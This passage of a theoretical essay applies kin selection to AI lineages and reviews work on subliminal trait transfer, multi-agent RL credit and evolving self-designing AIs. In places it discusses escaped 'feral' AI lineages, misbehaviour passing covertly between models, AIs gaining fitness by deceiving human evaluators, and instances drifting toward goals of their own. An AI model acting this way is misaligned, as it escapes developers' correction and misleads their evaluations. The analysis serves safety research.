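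All sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. Attempts to wipe out a feral AI would favour whichever variants survived them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes transmissible cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils, whose cells escaped the body that produced them and now pass from animal to animal, evolving as independent populations. An AI lineage that escaped in this way would fit the theory of kin selection much better than a commercial model does, because its numbers would depend on what its members did for themselves and one another. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for a measurable boundary between controlled breeding and an uncontrolled ecosystem, since regulators cannot otherwise tell when a system has crossed it.

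### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution

The dispute over who does the selecting does not settle how a population changes from one generation to the next. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to compare three mechanisms for this change.

Each individual chooses action *a* or action *b*. In every generation only one action works, and it is the same one for everybody. Only individuals that chose it have offspring. If *a* works 80% of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 80% of its members choose *a*. A lineage in which everybody chose *a* would die out the first time *b* worked.

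Now suppose conditions have just changed, and nearly everyone belongs to a lineage in which only 20% choose *a*. Under Darwinian evolution, members of a lineage inherit a fixed behaviour, so the population can adapt only if a better lineage outgrows the old one. With these numbers, a lineage that already has the best behaviour grows on average about 2.3 times as fast per generation. If it starts as one individual in a million, it needs about 17 generations to become as numerous as the old lineage. This takes longer if the lineage starts out rarer, and if no such lineage exists, the population never reaches the best behaviour.

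Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn during their lives, and their offspring start from what the parents learned, so adaptation no longer depends on a rare lineage that has the right behaviour by luck. The name comes from the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought animals pass on traits they acquire. Under agent-directed evolution, individuals generate several variants of themselves, test them, keep the best for further learning, and decide how many variants to try.

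Lo and Zhao show that, if learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest of the three and Darwinian evolution the slowest. Trying more variants always speeds up agent-directed evolution, though with diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, the gain grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 100 to 1,000 adds about as much as going from 10 to 100. However, if the evaluation rewards the wrong behaviour, a wider search reaches that behaviour sooner, while measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, but perhaps slowly.

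Hamilton's rule concerns only the Darwinian part of this model, in which some lineages outgrow others. Training by gradient descent is closer to the Lamarckian part, and choosing among checkpoints resembles the agent-directed part, with people as the agents. If AI agents took over the testing and their tests happened to favour work resembling their own, a lineage could come to favour itself through biased evaluation, without kin selection.

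### Five departures from biology

#### Developers design variation

Biologists usually treat mutations as random with respect to what would be useful, so when animals help their kin in complex, well-adjusted ways, that is evidence that helping kin was advantageous in the past. Developers change models on purpose, and Boudry and Friederich add that they can make large changes at once. In cells with a nucleus, copying leaves at most about one error for every ten billion letters of DNA, while one round of fine-tuning can change every weight in a model.

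This breaks the premise that a social trait becomes common because of its effects on reproduction. The full form of Price's equation allows for such cases by adding a second term to the covariance between fitness and a trait. That term covers the average difference between parents and their offspring, which biologists can often neglect. Suppose that half of the versions of a model help their copies, and that these versions are parents to 60 of the next 100. Selection alone would raise the share of helpers from 50% to 60%. But if developers train the habit out of 48 of those 60, only 12% of the new generation helps. Boudry argues that something like this already happens with deception, which companies respond to by retraining their models.

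#### Models can inherit what others learned

A ground squirrel that learns where hawks hunt does not pass that knowledge on in its genes. Similarly, an AI model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so one instance does not inherit another's experience. But a developer can train the next version on records of what the instances did. Rainey calls this pattern "persistence without descent" because the system keeps its improvements through repeated updating without having offspring.

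Training can break kin selection's assumption that an individual's actions do not change the heritable material it shares with its relatives. A queen bee passes on genes for helping even though she does not help. But suppose one instance of a model lowers its own score to raise a sibling's, and the developer trains the next version only on records of high-scoring instances. The next version learns from the sibling that received the help, so the habit of helping could fade even though the two instances had identical weights and the sibling gained far more than the helper lost.

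#### People do the copying, and it is nearly free

Hamilton's rule counts gains and losses in offspring. An AI instance that a sibling saves from a crash does not get more copies as a result, because a company decides how many instances to run based on demand and chip supply. Help can change the size of a lineage only by influencing someone's decision.

Easy copying also changes what counts as a sacrifice. If a company can restart an instance from the same file in seconds, the lineage loses almost nothing when the instance shuts down to make room for a sibling, and gains almost nothing when a sibling saves it. But customers and computing time are scarce, so help between copies could still matter to selection if it improved a team's work and led someone to run more copies, much as Muir bred from hens whose cages had good results.

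#### Few lineages compete

Taylor's model has infinitely many patches, so luck on one patch averages out across the others. But only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and a model may succeed because its owner has more money or a better sales department. Even Hendrycks, who expects many varied agents, assumes that competition between them is a fair test of their traits.

Suppose four model lineages compete until only one remains, and each is equally likely to win. If one of them has a habit of helping its copies that doesn't affect its success, the habit has a one in four chance of becoming universal. In a haploid population of a million, a new mutation with no effect on fitness has a one in a million chance of becoming universal. The spread of a trait among a handful of lineages is therefore poor evidence that selection favoured it. The population is larger if one counts checkpoints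 inside a company, or the many modified versions of open-weight models, whose family trees researchers have begun to reconstruct.

#### A model can have many parents

An animal inherits its genes from one or two parents, so a family tree gives a good estimate of its relatedness to others. A language model can start from one developer's weights, learn from the outputs of another developer's model, and train on a lot of internet text written by other AIs. Boudry and Friederich call this horizontal transmission and argue that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages mix. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares horizontal transmission to bacteria acquiring genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria.

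Relatedness between AI models has to be measured separately for each trait, because a student model might share its teacher's way of reviewing code and have nothing else in common with it. A single number from a family tree therefore can't describe how related two models are. Competitors can also lower relatedness by imitation. If a model and its successor behave alike in 90% of cases, and competing models behave like them in 20%, the relatedness between model and successor is 0.875. If the competitors imitate the model until they behave like it in 80% of cases, that relatedness falls to 0.5.

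### Owls in a list of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can inherit a trait from its teacher through training data that doesn't mention it. They gave a language model a liking for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed anything else from the lists. A student model trained on the lists also came to prefer owls. Bad behaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two had different base models, meaning that their further training started from different weights.

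A short calculation suggests why the base model matters. Let *d* be the small change in weights that made the teacher favor owls. On a given input, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by roughly *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student still has the base model's weights. Training it to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's moves its weights by a small multiple of *JᵀJd*. The component of this movement along *d* is proportional to |*Jd*|², which cannot be negative because it is a sum of squares.

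Whatever the inputs, the student cannot move away from the teacher along the direction that produced the liking for owls, and it will usually move towards the teacher. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a single small training step. The guarantee does not hold for a student with a different base, because its *J* is different.

A teacher's outputs can therefore pass on two kinds of trait. Any capable student can learn traits that the text shows, such as a style or a method. Others pass mainly to students that started from the same weights as the teacher, and a developer can't remove these by reading through the data. If a disposition to favour copies behaved like the liking for owls, it could pass from one fine-tuned version to another through unrelated text.

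bturtel, in *Darwin's LLMs*, infers from the owl experiment that traits could spread through a population of models much faster than by reproduction, perhaps through innocuous text that someone posts online. The dependence on a shared base makes this less likely between rival families of models, though still possible within one family.

If versions of a model train on one another's outputs, a trait could spread through the family in a way that would be easy to mistake for kin selection. After a few rounds, all the versions might help their relatives, even if helping had never led to extra copies of any of them. A habit of accepting help without giving it could spread in the same way, even if the models with that habit did no better than the helpers.

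## What Hamilton's rule predicts for copies of one model

Copies of one weights file look like an easy case for Hamilton's rule, unlike a model with many parents, which has no single relatedness to the rest of its family. The copies share every weight, so r seems to be 1, and selection should favor instances helping one another whenever b exceeds c.

Clones in nature help one another to an extreme degree. A female aphid can reproduce without mating and found a colony of daughters identical to herself. In some species, part of the young become soldiers that often die attacking predators, and some soldiers never reproduce. The cells of an animal's body, which descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes, go further. Skin cells harden and die to form the body's outer layer, and only eggs or sperm pass the genes to offspring.

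Nearly all aphids form clones, but only a small minority of species have soldiers. A relatedness of 1 gives relatives the lowest threshold for helping, but there must still be some way to help that adds more to the recipient's reproduction than it takes from the helper's.

### Superorganisms and copy clans

The strongest form of the argument concerns copies of people. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job, and that anyone with a spare computer could copy. It calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, and compares the evolution of such groups to that of kin altruism, multicellular life and social insects.

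Willingness to be deleted would make these groups very productive. Human workers get tired and bored, but an owner could save an emulation when it was working at its best, start a copy for each short task and delete the copy when it finished. An emulation that cared about its own survival would want to escape this arrangement, but a member of a superorganism would accept it. An owner could also train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Shulman thought that cheap copying would push wages down to about the cost of running an emulation. A lineage with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for hardware, until superorganisms made up most of the population.

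Shulman thought the reason for the sacrifice mattered little. Some emulations might regard a copy from the night before as themselves, and others might value a cause more than their lives. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the original body and builds an identical one elsewhere. The abstract of Shulman's talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) extends the argument beyond emulations to any intelligent program that people can copy cheaply.

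The economist Robin Hanson describes a similar world in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls the emulations "ems" and the set of all copies of one human a "clan". He expects about a thousand clans to earn most of the wages and to discriminate against less common ones. Ems would trust their clans more than people now trust their families or even an identical twin, so a clan would borrow, vote and negotiate as a unit, and would try to keep its members from competing with each other. Most of the work would be done by "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close. An em would think of a deleted spur as a part of its own life that it had chosen not to remember.

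Hanson still thought Shulman's conclusion went too far. In his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argued that large organisations find it expensive to keep everyone's values the same. Copies that adapt to different jobs cannot easily merge into one mind again, and a lineage learns more slowly if its owner keeps returning to a single saved state. He also argued that contracts could secure most of the gains without devotion to the group, because an em could agree before making a copy that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson granted that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate a little better than other workers.

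Employers might also resist. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson agrees that copies have stronger reasons to cooperate than family members do. But he argues that industrial economies had to weaken family clans because clans kept people from moving to new cities and jobs and from dealing fairly with outsiders. Firms would be wary of copy clans for the same reason and would avoid relying too much on any one of them. These firms would be a little like the breeders in the domestication argument, but they would select against nepotism on purpose.

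Shulman and Hanson were reasoning about systems that did not exist, and neither tested the idea. Shulman's argument is consistent with Hamilton's rule, but only because of the market he imagined, in which lineages come from different people and differ in their readiness to sacrifice, copies mostly help members of their own lineage, and lineages compete for hardware. It is far from obvious that any of these conditions holds for copies of a commercial AI model.

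### Copies that compete with copies

If every instance competing for a resource is a copy of the same model, like the cloned lizards that had an island to themselves, selection has no variation to act on. It therefore cannot strengthen or weaken a tendency to help, however large b is.

Different versions of a model can provide the variation, but then it matters who receives the help. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 instances, split equally among five versions, and only one version helps. Let b = 3 and c = 1 as before, and suppose the company gives out the next 1,000 places according to results. If helpers assist whichever instance they come across, only a fifth of the help reaches their own version, which falls from 200 places to 86. A larger b makes the fall smaller but never turns it into a rise. If helpers assist only their own version, it rises from 200 places to 429. Each helper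 has 199 exact copies in both cases, but its version gains places only in the second, where all the help goes to those copies.

*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024) reports a simulation of agents whose neural networks had different weights, unlike those of identical copies. The networks evolved continuously, with no separate rounds, in an environment meant to be ecologically realistic. The agents could distinguish adults, infants and their own offspring but had no other mechanism specific to kin, and feeding of relatives evolved anyway. Because selection acted on differences between networks, the result supports Shulman's picture of competing lineages but provides little evidence about instances of a single network.

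A shared budget creates a further problem, similar to Taylor's cancellation. If a company has set aside enough chips for exactly 1,000 copies of one model, it will run 1,000 copies whether or not they help each other. The lineage therefore neither gains nor loses by helping, whereas in Taylor's patches the benefits to neighbours cancel but the cost remains.

Most companies probably allocate chips in a way that falls between a fixed budget and an open contest. Suppose ten models share the chips equally, and one of them has instances that help each other, which triples its results. If the company reallocates all the chips according to results, this model's share rises from 10% to 25% in one round. If the company reallocates only a tenth of the chips this way, the share rises to 11.5%. Selection favors the model whose instances help each other in both cases, but it is ten times slower in the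 second.

The bacteria experiment showed how local competition lowers effective relatedness, but the same formula leaves identical copies unaffected. If nine tenths of the competition is inside the group, a relatedness of 1 stays at 1, while a relatedness of 0.9 falls to 0.47. A few instances of another version in each group would be enough to lower relatedness from 1 to 0.9. Help that raises the recipient's fitness by twice as much as it lowers the helper's would then spread when competition was global and decline when it was mostly local. The r = 1 argument therefore holds up well under local competition only while groups consist purely of copies.

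### A derivation from the training formula

The cases so far involve selection among whole models. Reinforcement learning instead changes the weights of a single model, and the result depends on credit assignment. The analysis below is derived from the standard formula for this kind of training and is not a published finding.

In the policy-gradient formula, each action moves the weights by an amount proportional to

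credit × ∇ log π(action)

Here π(action) is the probability the model gives to the action, and ∇ log π(action) is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. An action with high credit therefore becomes more common. The credit is usually a reward minus some average, but subtracting it does not affect the calculation below.

Suppose two instances with the same weights each decide once, at the same moment, whether to help the other. Each helps with probability q. Helping costs the helper c and gives the partner b. If the model turns a single internal score into the probability q by the usual S-shaped curve, a short calculation gives the average push on that score:

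average push = q(1 − q) × (average credit after helping − average credit after not helping)

Let b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.5, and suppose each action is credited only with the reward of the instance that took it. An instance that helps loses 1 and has an even chance of receiving 3, so it averages 0.5. An instance that doesn't help averages 1.5. Helping therefore lowers an instance's average reward by 1, which is c. The benefit b doesn't affect this difference, because the partner is equally likely to help whatever the instance does.

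If the credit also includes a share *a* of the partner's reward, the difference in credit between helping and not helping becomes *ab* − *c*, because helping raises the partner's reward by *b*. If the partner's whole reward counts, *a* is 1 and the difference is *b* − *c*.

| What the credit for an action contains | Difference in credit | With b = 3 and c = 1 | Chance of helping after one step from 0.5 |
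| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own reward only | −c | −1 | 0.44 |
| Own reward and a fifth of the partner's | 0.2b − c | −0.4 | 0.48 |
| Own reward and half of the partner's | 0.5b − c | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Own reward and all of the partner's | b − c | 2 | 0.62 |

The last column is for a step that moves the score by exactly the average push. Real steps are usually much smaller, but there are many of them, and the sign stays the same for as long as *a* does.

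The first row follows from the formula treating the partner as part of the environment. When the partner's help raises an instance's reward, that reward strengthens whatever the instance itself was doing at the time, not the partner's decision to help. The row may look wrong because the two instances have the same weights, so any change that makes one more helpful also makes the other more helpful. Each instance earns q(b − c) on average, which rises with q, so it seems that a model that wanted more reward for its instances would learn to help. If the developer also credited the partner's action with the reward it brought the instance, the difference would be b − c, which is the same as setting *a* to 1.

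The push, q(1 − q)(ab − c), has almost the same form as the change in the helpers' share under natural selection, p(1 − p)(rb − c) divided by mean fitness. Relatedness, r, depends on who meets whom, whereas a developer sets *a* by deciding what to include in each action's credit. So *a* can be 0 between exact copies or 1 between models that have nothing in common.

Choosing among checkpoints works differently from training. A developer who ranks versions by the average score of their instances ranks them by q(b − c). With the same numbers, a version that helps 60% of the time averages 1.2 and one that helps 40% of the time averages 0.8, so the developer keeps the more helpful version, as Muir did with families of hens.

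Training and checkpoint selection can therefore favor opposite behaviors within one project. If each action is credited only with its own instance's reward, q falls from 0.5 towards 0, and the average score falls from 1 towards 0. A developer who saves checkpoints during training and keeps the one with the best average will keep an early one, from before the model unlearned the habit.

The derivation assumes that the instances choose once and at the same time, so an instance cannot repay help or punish a refusal. It also assumes that the costs and benefits are fixed and add up, and that the instances cannot see each other's reasoning. If they could, one instance could make its help depend on the other's.

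### Training set-ups that resemble each case

Much AI training involves a single instance with no partner. According to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), developers train today's agents from this single-agent perspective, as if any other agents were part of a fixed environment. Such training doesn't directly reward or penalize helping copies. If a model trained this way tended to protect its copies, that tendency would need another explanation, such as the influence of human writing about loyalty.

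Piche and colleagues also tested play with a partner, using small open-weight models from three families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Each model played two-person games against itself, with each player credited for its own reward, which is the case where the push is −c. One of the games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting in any single round but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers called the two moves A and B so that the models would not recognise the game. All the models started more cooperative than a purely greedy player and drifted towards greed.

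The game Trust-and-Split shows how little the size of the benefit matters. Two players divide ten coins in each round. Each holds a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both say how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, they get five each. The player with the losing hand could give up its five coins, losing 5 points and giving its partner 50. Here b is ten times c, so Hamilton's rule would favor helping even at a relatedness just above 0.1.

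Although the models were playing copies of themselves, they learned not to give way. They reported their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins. Their average reward was 27.5 points per round, the same as two players earn by always splitting the coins evenly. When the researchers instead credited both players with the sum of the two rewards, making *a* equal to 1, the average rose to 49.9 out of a possible 50. The derivation ignores reciprocity, which the game allows through its ten rounds and messages, but the results closely match the derivation's predictions.

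The cooperative models had not learned to favour copies. Like Hamilton's rabbits, they cooperated indiscriminately. When they met models trained only on their own reward, they kept giving way and earned 17.5 points per round while their opponents earned 50.6.

In the harder games, some Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy play would have, before they collapsed into playing greedily. A developer choosing checkpoints by average reward could have kept one from that period, as the derivation suggests.

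OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions of the video game Dota 2 in 2019, falls between these extremes. The game has two teams of five heroes, and OpenAI ran a separate copy of one network, with about 159 million weights, for each hero on its team. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a setting called team spirit, τ, which determines how much the heroes share their rewards. Each hero receives (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team's average. Each teammate's reward therefore has a weight of τ/5 and the hero's own has a weight of 1 − 4τ/5, so *a*, the ratio of the two, is τ / (5 − 4τ).

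With b = 3 and c = 1, *a* has to exceed 1/3, which requires τ above about 0.71. At a team spirit of one half, *a* is only 1/6, and training would discourage this kind of help between five copies of one network. Berner and colleagues eventually wanted τ to be 1, because they cared about the team's success, but they found that a lower value made early training less noisy. With full sharing, a hero's action can earn credit for something a teammate did at the other end of the map, so the average push towards teamwork takes many more games to show.

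In 80% of the training games, the latest version of the network played both teams. The program subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward, so at full team spirit *a* was 1 towards four copies and −1 towards the other five, although all ten had the same weights. The network could learn to help some of its copies and kill the others because its input showed which team each hero was on.

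OpenAI rated saved versions by their results in whole games against a pool of earlier versions and other reference players. A developer who picked versions by this rating would be close to the b − c case, because a team's result includes what each hero gives up for the others.

A developer can also make *a* vary from moment to moment. In Advantage Alignment, the method that Piche and colleagues recommend, an action's credit includes the partner's gain multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the player has done in recent rounds. The partner's gain counts in favour of the action if the player has done well and against it if the player has done badly. Models trained this way averaged 41.6 points per round with their own copies and about 26 against greedy opponents, which earned 30. Their cooperation depended on how the partner behaved, not on whether it was a copy. The method failed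 in two of eight Trust-and-Split runs, which ended in greedy play.

None of these set-ups clearly rewards a model for treating copies better than other models. To do that, the credit must contain more of a copy's reward than of another model's, and something in the instance's input must correlate with the difference. Suppose nine in ten of a model's partners are copies whose rewards it fully shares, and it shares none of the others' rewards. If it cannot tell them apart, the average value of *a* is 0.9, and with b = 3 and c = 1 the push is 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7, so it learns to help every partner. If its prompt names the partner's model, it can learn to help only the copies.

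A model trained alongside its copies may learn to help copies, or it may learn another rule that fits the training equally well, such as helping whoever the prompt calls a teammate. If every teammate in training was a copy, both rules would earn the same rewards, and the difference would appear only on a team that also included other models. Biologists solve the same problem by moving chicks between nests. A developer could solve it by training on mixed teams from the start, which would weaken any connection between being helped and being a copy.

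### Shared goals compared with shared genes

Two cloned aphids have the same genes, but each one's hunger makes it feed itself. If there is only enough sap for one, their identical genes give each the same reason to push the other away, and neither will give way unless kin selection overcomes this.

Instances of an AI model can share a goal in a stronger sense. Suppose a company starts ten instances and instructs each to get the same program to pass its tests, so that all ten are working towards one state of the world. If one instance is close to a solution and short of computing time, another can give up its own time without losing anything it was aiming for. An observer would see copies sacrificing themselves for copies whenever b exceeded c. Neither selection for helping kin nor any idea of being the same model is needed to explain this, since an instance of a rival company's model with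 the same instruction would be just as good an ally.

*Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* measures relatedness by agents' goals, so a rival's model with similar goals would be a close relative. Two instances of one model negotiating a house sale, one for the buyer and one for the seller, would be distant relatives despite having identical weights.

Copies that share the goal "maximise my reward" have different objectives, because "my" refers to a different instance in each. Ten such copies have the same weights and instruction but ten separate objectives, and if the reward is limited, they compete for it. A reader of Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias made the same objection to superorganisms, arguing that if all ems (brain emulations) believe the individual comes first, they share a value perfectly but still have no reason to sacrifice themselves for each other.

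Sharing a reward can turn rival copies into allies, as in the games with summed rewards. Copies would also have a common objective if the model took "my reward" to mean the reward of any instance with its weights. This would be explicit identification, and it would lead the model to help copies in situations where training had never rewarded it for doing so.

Shulman noticed that the original and its copies might disagree about when one copy should sacrifice for another. Suppose an emulation A cares only about its own future and makes two copies, B and C, which it regards equally as its future. A would want B to give up 1 unit if C gained 3. But if B inherits exactly A's attitude, it will refuse, because it cares about its own descendants and not about C. A therefore has a reason to change its copies' values before it starts them, so that B and C care about each other.

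An animal mother is equally related to all her young, so by Hamilton's rule she gains whenever one of them gives up something that benefits another more than it harms the giver. The giver gains only if a full sibling benefits more than twice as much as the giver loses. This disagreement between mother and young comes from the difference in relatedness. Two copies of one model, A and B, have no such difference, so any disagreement between them comes entirely from what each cares about. A developer has more control than either the mother or A because it can write the goal into every instance's instructions, though instructions do not always determine what a model pursues.

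Copies can also start with the same goals and later develop different ones. Shulman thought copies would "initially" share their motives and then diverge as their experiences differed, and suggested deleting each copy after a short time to prevent this. Instances of a language model normally keep the same weights while they work, but they read different documents and receive different messages, some of which may contain new instructions. A long-running instance may end up pursuing a goal that the other instances don't share.

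Hanson pointed out that agents with identical values can still coordinate poorly. For example, two copies of a model that both want a program to pass its tests may undo each other's repairs because each has seen only half of the error messages. Leaving each other clear notes would help them more than any increase in concern for the lineage.

A shared goal and a disposition to favour copies can produce the same behaviour, so an experimenter has to separate them, much as one would separate the effects of a shared nest from those of shared ancestry. The experiment would pair copies that have opposed goals, and different models that have the same goal. If help follows the goal in both kinds of pair, copies help each other only because they share a goal.

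## Mathematical models of competing AI lineages

Pairing copies that have opposed goals would show why today's instances help one another, but not which lineages take over when many compete for a long time. Hendrycks's critics wanted an explicit model of that competition, and three papers from 2026 model parts of it. They cover AIs that design their own successors, copies that succeed or fail together, and AIs that rely on people to restore them after a breakdown.

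### AIs that design their successors

Mutations are small and roughly reversible, but an AI designing its successor could produce something quite unlike itself in one step. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) therefore represents AI evolution as a branching tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with its own probability. The population moves outwards along the branches and never returns to an earlier program.

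People cannot choose what a program will design, but they decide how much computing power its successors get. This amount is the program's fitness. People run two successors of a program with a fitness of 2 for every one they run of a program with a fitness of 1.

Harris predicts a program's long-run success from its lineage exponent, the average factor by which the number of its descendants grows per generation over a great many generations. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 0.5 and all its descendants have 1.2. A starts with six times as many successors, but a single generation doesn't affect the long-run average, so the exponents are 1.1 for A and 1.2 for B. B's lineage is larger from the 22nd generation on, and its share of the population then approaches 100%.

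The model therefore favours programs that design good successors over programs that only perform well themselves. Skill at designing successors is a lineage-favouring disposition in its effects, but a program can have it without any concept of a lineage. Harris treats a program's designs as a mechanical result of its code and the computer it runs on, and declines to attribute intentions to the program.

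This competition need not make AIs steadily fitter. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed that selection without mutation can only raise a population's average fitness, but designing a successor amounts to an enormous mutation. Harris's simplest counterexample is a tree without branches, in which each program is certain to design one particular successor. Only one kind of program exists at any time, so people have nothing to choose between. Fitness can then follow any path, including 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on towards zero.

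Fitness rises if at least a fixed fraction of every program's descendants are exact copies of it that make only exact copies of themselves. Harris calls this condition η-locking, where η is the fraction. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value any program on the tree can reach.

Suppose that at least 5% of every unlocked program's successors are locked copies, which only copy themselves, and that the highest reachable fitness is 2. The unlocked programs can then multiply by at most 1.9 per generation, which is 95% of 2. Locked copies of a program with a fitness of 1.95 multiply by 1.95 per generation, so they eventually outnumber the unlocked programs. Locked copies of still fitter programs overtake these in turn, until nearly the whole population is locked.

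A weaker guarantee isn't enough. If every program has only a 5% chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can rise and fall forever. Without an upper limit on fitness, even locking can fail. A new program may be so fit that its successors vastly outnumber all the older copies, and most of these successors may be unfit.

Harris assumes that every program produces some locked copies, so programs with this tendency never compete against programs without it. The model therefore doesn't show that selection favours AIs that copy themselves exactly.

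The paper also considers AIs whose fitness is the sum of their real capability and their success at deceiving human evaluators. If the two evolve independently, and the conditions for convergence hold, both rise to their highest reachable values. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests, which AIs might still exploit but which would not specifically reward deceiving people. The proof would also work for any other trait that independently adds to its bearer's own fitness, but it doesn't cover helping others, which adds to their fitness instead.

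The model's main limitation for studying kin selection is that a program's fitness depends on that program alone. Programs cannot send one another messages, share computing power or change their behaviour according to which others are running. In Hamilton's rule, b, the benefit to the recipient, is therefore always zero. Two locked copies of one program are as closely related as programs can be, but neither can help the other. The model can reward a parent for designing successful descendants, but it cannot represent help between siblings, and Harris names kin altruism as a topic for later work. The tree also leaves out merged code and partly reused systems, so it cannot represent an AI model with many parents.

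### Copies that succeed or fail together

Copies can also affect the fate of their lineage without helping one another, through how they divide between two actions. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, consider a lineage whose copies all face the same choice at the same time. For example, an assistant might have to choose between sending a requested document, which completes its task, and withholding it because a rule of conduct forbids sharing it. As in Lo and Zhao's comparison of Darwinian and Lamarckian evolution, the environment rewards the same action for every copy in each generation, and only the copies that took it leave descendants.

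Suppose again that the environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in the rest. A single copy is most likely to be rewarded if it always takes the task action, but a lineage whose copies all did so would last only five generations on average.

Suppose a share *f* of the copies takes the task action, and each rewarded copy leaves two copies. The lineage multiplies by 2*f* in a task generation and by 2(1 − *f*) in a conduct generation. These factors multiply over time, so long-run growth per generation is 2 × *f*^0.8 × (1 − *f*)^0.2.

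| Share of copies taking the task action | Chance that any one copy earns a reward | Long-run growth of the lineage per generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 74% | 1.16 |
| 99% | 79% | 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

The lineage grows fastest when its copies split 80 to 20, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Brennan and colleagues prove that in this kind of environment the best split always matches the frequency of the rewards.

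The average number of descendants gives the wrong answer here. A lineage with 99% of its copies on the task action multiplies by 1.59 in an average generation, compared with 1.36 for the 80 to 20 lineage. The 99% lineage has the higher average because of a few very lucky histories in which the environment hardly ever rewards conduct. In almost every other history, it dwindles away.

This is the clearest case of a disposition that serves a lineage without the copies needing any concept of a lineage. Each copy only needs to choose the task action four times in five, and it doesn't have to know that other copies exist. Someone watching a single copy would think it sometimes made a bad bet for no reason.

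However, a copy that withholds the document does not help the copies that send it, which succeed or fail as they would have anyway. Biologists call this mix of behaviors bet-hedging. A familiar example is the desert plant whose seeds do not all germinate in the same year.

It is debatable whether the copies in the minority sacrifice anything. They do if one counts copies, but not if one counts shares of the next generation. In a lineage of 100 copies, a copy that takes the conduct action has a one in five chance of founding a twentieth of the next generation, and a copy that takes the task action has a four in five chance of founding an eightieth. Each therefore founds 1% of the next generation on average.

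Splitting helps the lineage only because the copies share a risk. If each copy worked for a different customer, and the customers judged independently, about 80% of the copies that took the task action would earn a reward in every generation. No single generation could wipe out the lineage, and it would grow fastest if every copy always took the task action. If the copies shared one verdict in half of the generations and had separate verdicts in the rest, the lineage would grow fastest with 88% of copies taking the task action. The copies are equally related in all these cases, so relatedness alone does not determine which behaviour is best for the lineage.

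Training may not produce the same disposition as selection between lineages. Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks in an environment with 144 situations, each with its own frequency of rewards. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward and took each action with the predicted probability. One network that kept training on its whole history came close to the ideal split between actions. A lineage that followed this network would have been about 10% smaller than the best possible lineage after 100 generations.

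Other networks learned by REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning that strengthens an agent's own rewarded actions. These drifted towards always taking the action that earned rewards more often. A lineage that acted as they did would have fallen behind the best one by a factor of three or more in each generation. This fits the earlier derivation from the training formula, in which an instance learns what is best for itself if its actions are credited only with its own reward. The networks were tiny, and Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on a language model but do not run it.

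The 80 to 20 result also depends on a harsh rule of reproduction, which commercial AI development rarely follows. If a copy that took the task action in a conduct generation still left a tenth as many copies as a rewarded one, the best share of copies taking the task action would rise to 89%. If it left a fifth as many, the lineage would do best with every copy taking the task action. The result requires a large lineage too. Ten copies that each choose the task action four times in five will all choose it in about one generation in nine, so even at the best share they face a 2% risk of extinction per generation.

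The environment determines which habit helps a lineage survive. Developers often test AIs in a sandbox where an automatic scorer checks only whether they completed the task. Selection there favours a lineage whose copies always take the task action, but that lineage would soon die out among people who sometimes reward restraint.

### Humans in the place of relatives

Shared risk can also lead selection to favour helping others, even non-relatives. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) study AIs that depend on people to recover from failures. The instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a fault or a power shortage can stop all of them at once. Such a shock occurs with probability *p* in each AI generation (one cycle of training and deployment). After a shock, an instance leaves copies only if people restore it or the lineage can restore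 itself.

Each instance either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on serving people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or spends everything on its own replication. People may restore an instance after a shock or reward it in normal times, for instance with hardware or capital. They do this with probability *s* for an aligned instance and 1 − *s* for a self-directed one. Their targeting accuracy, *s*, is 1 if they always pick out the aligned instances and 1/2 if they can't tell the difference or don't care.

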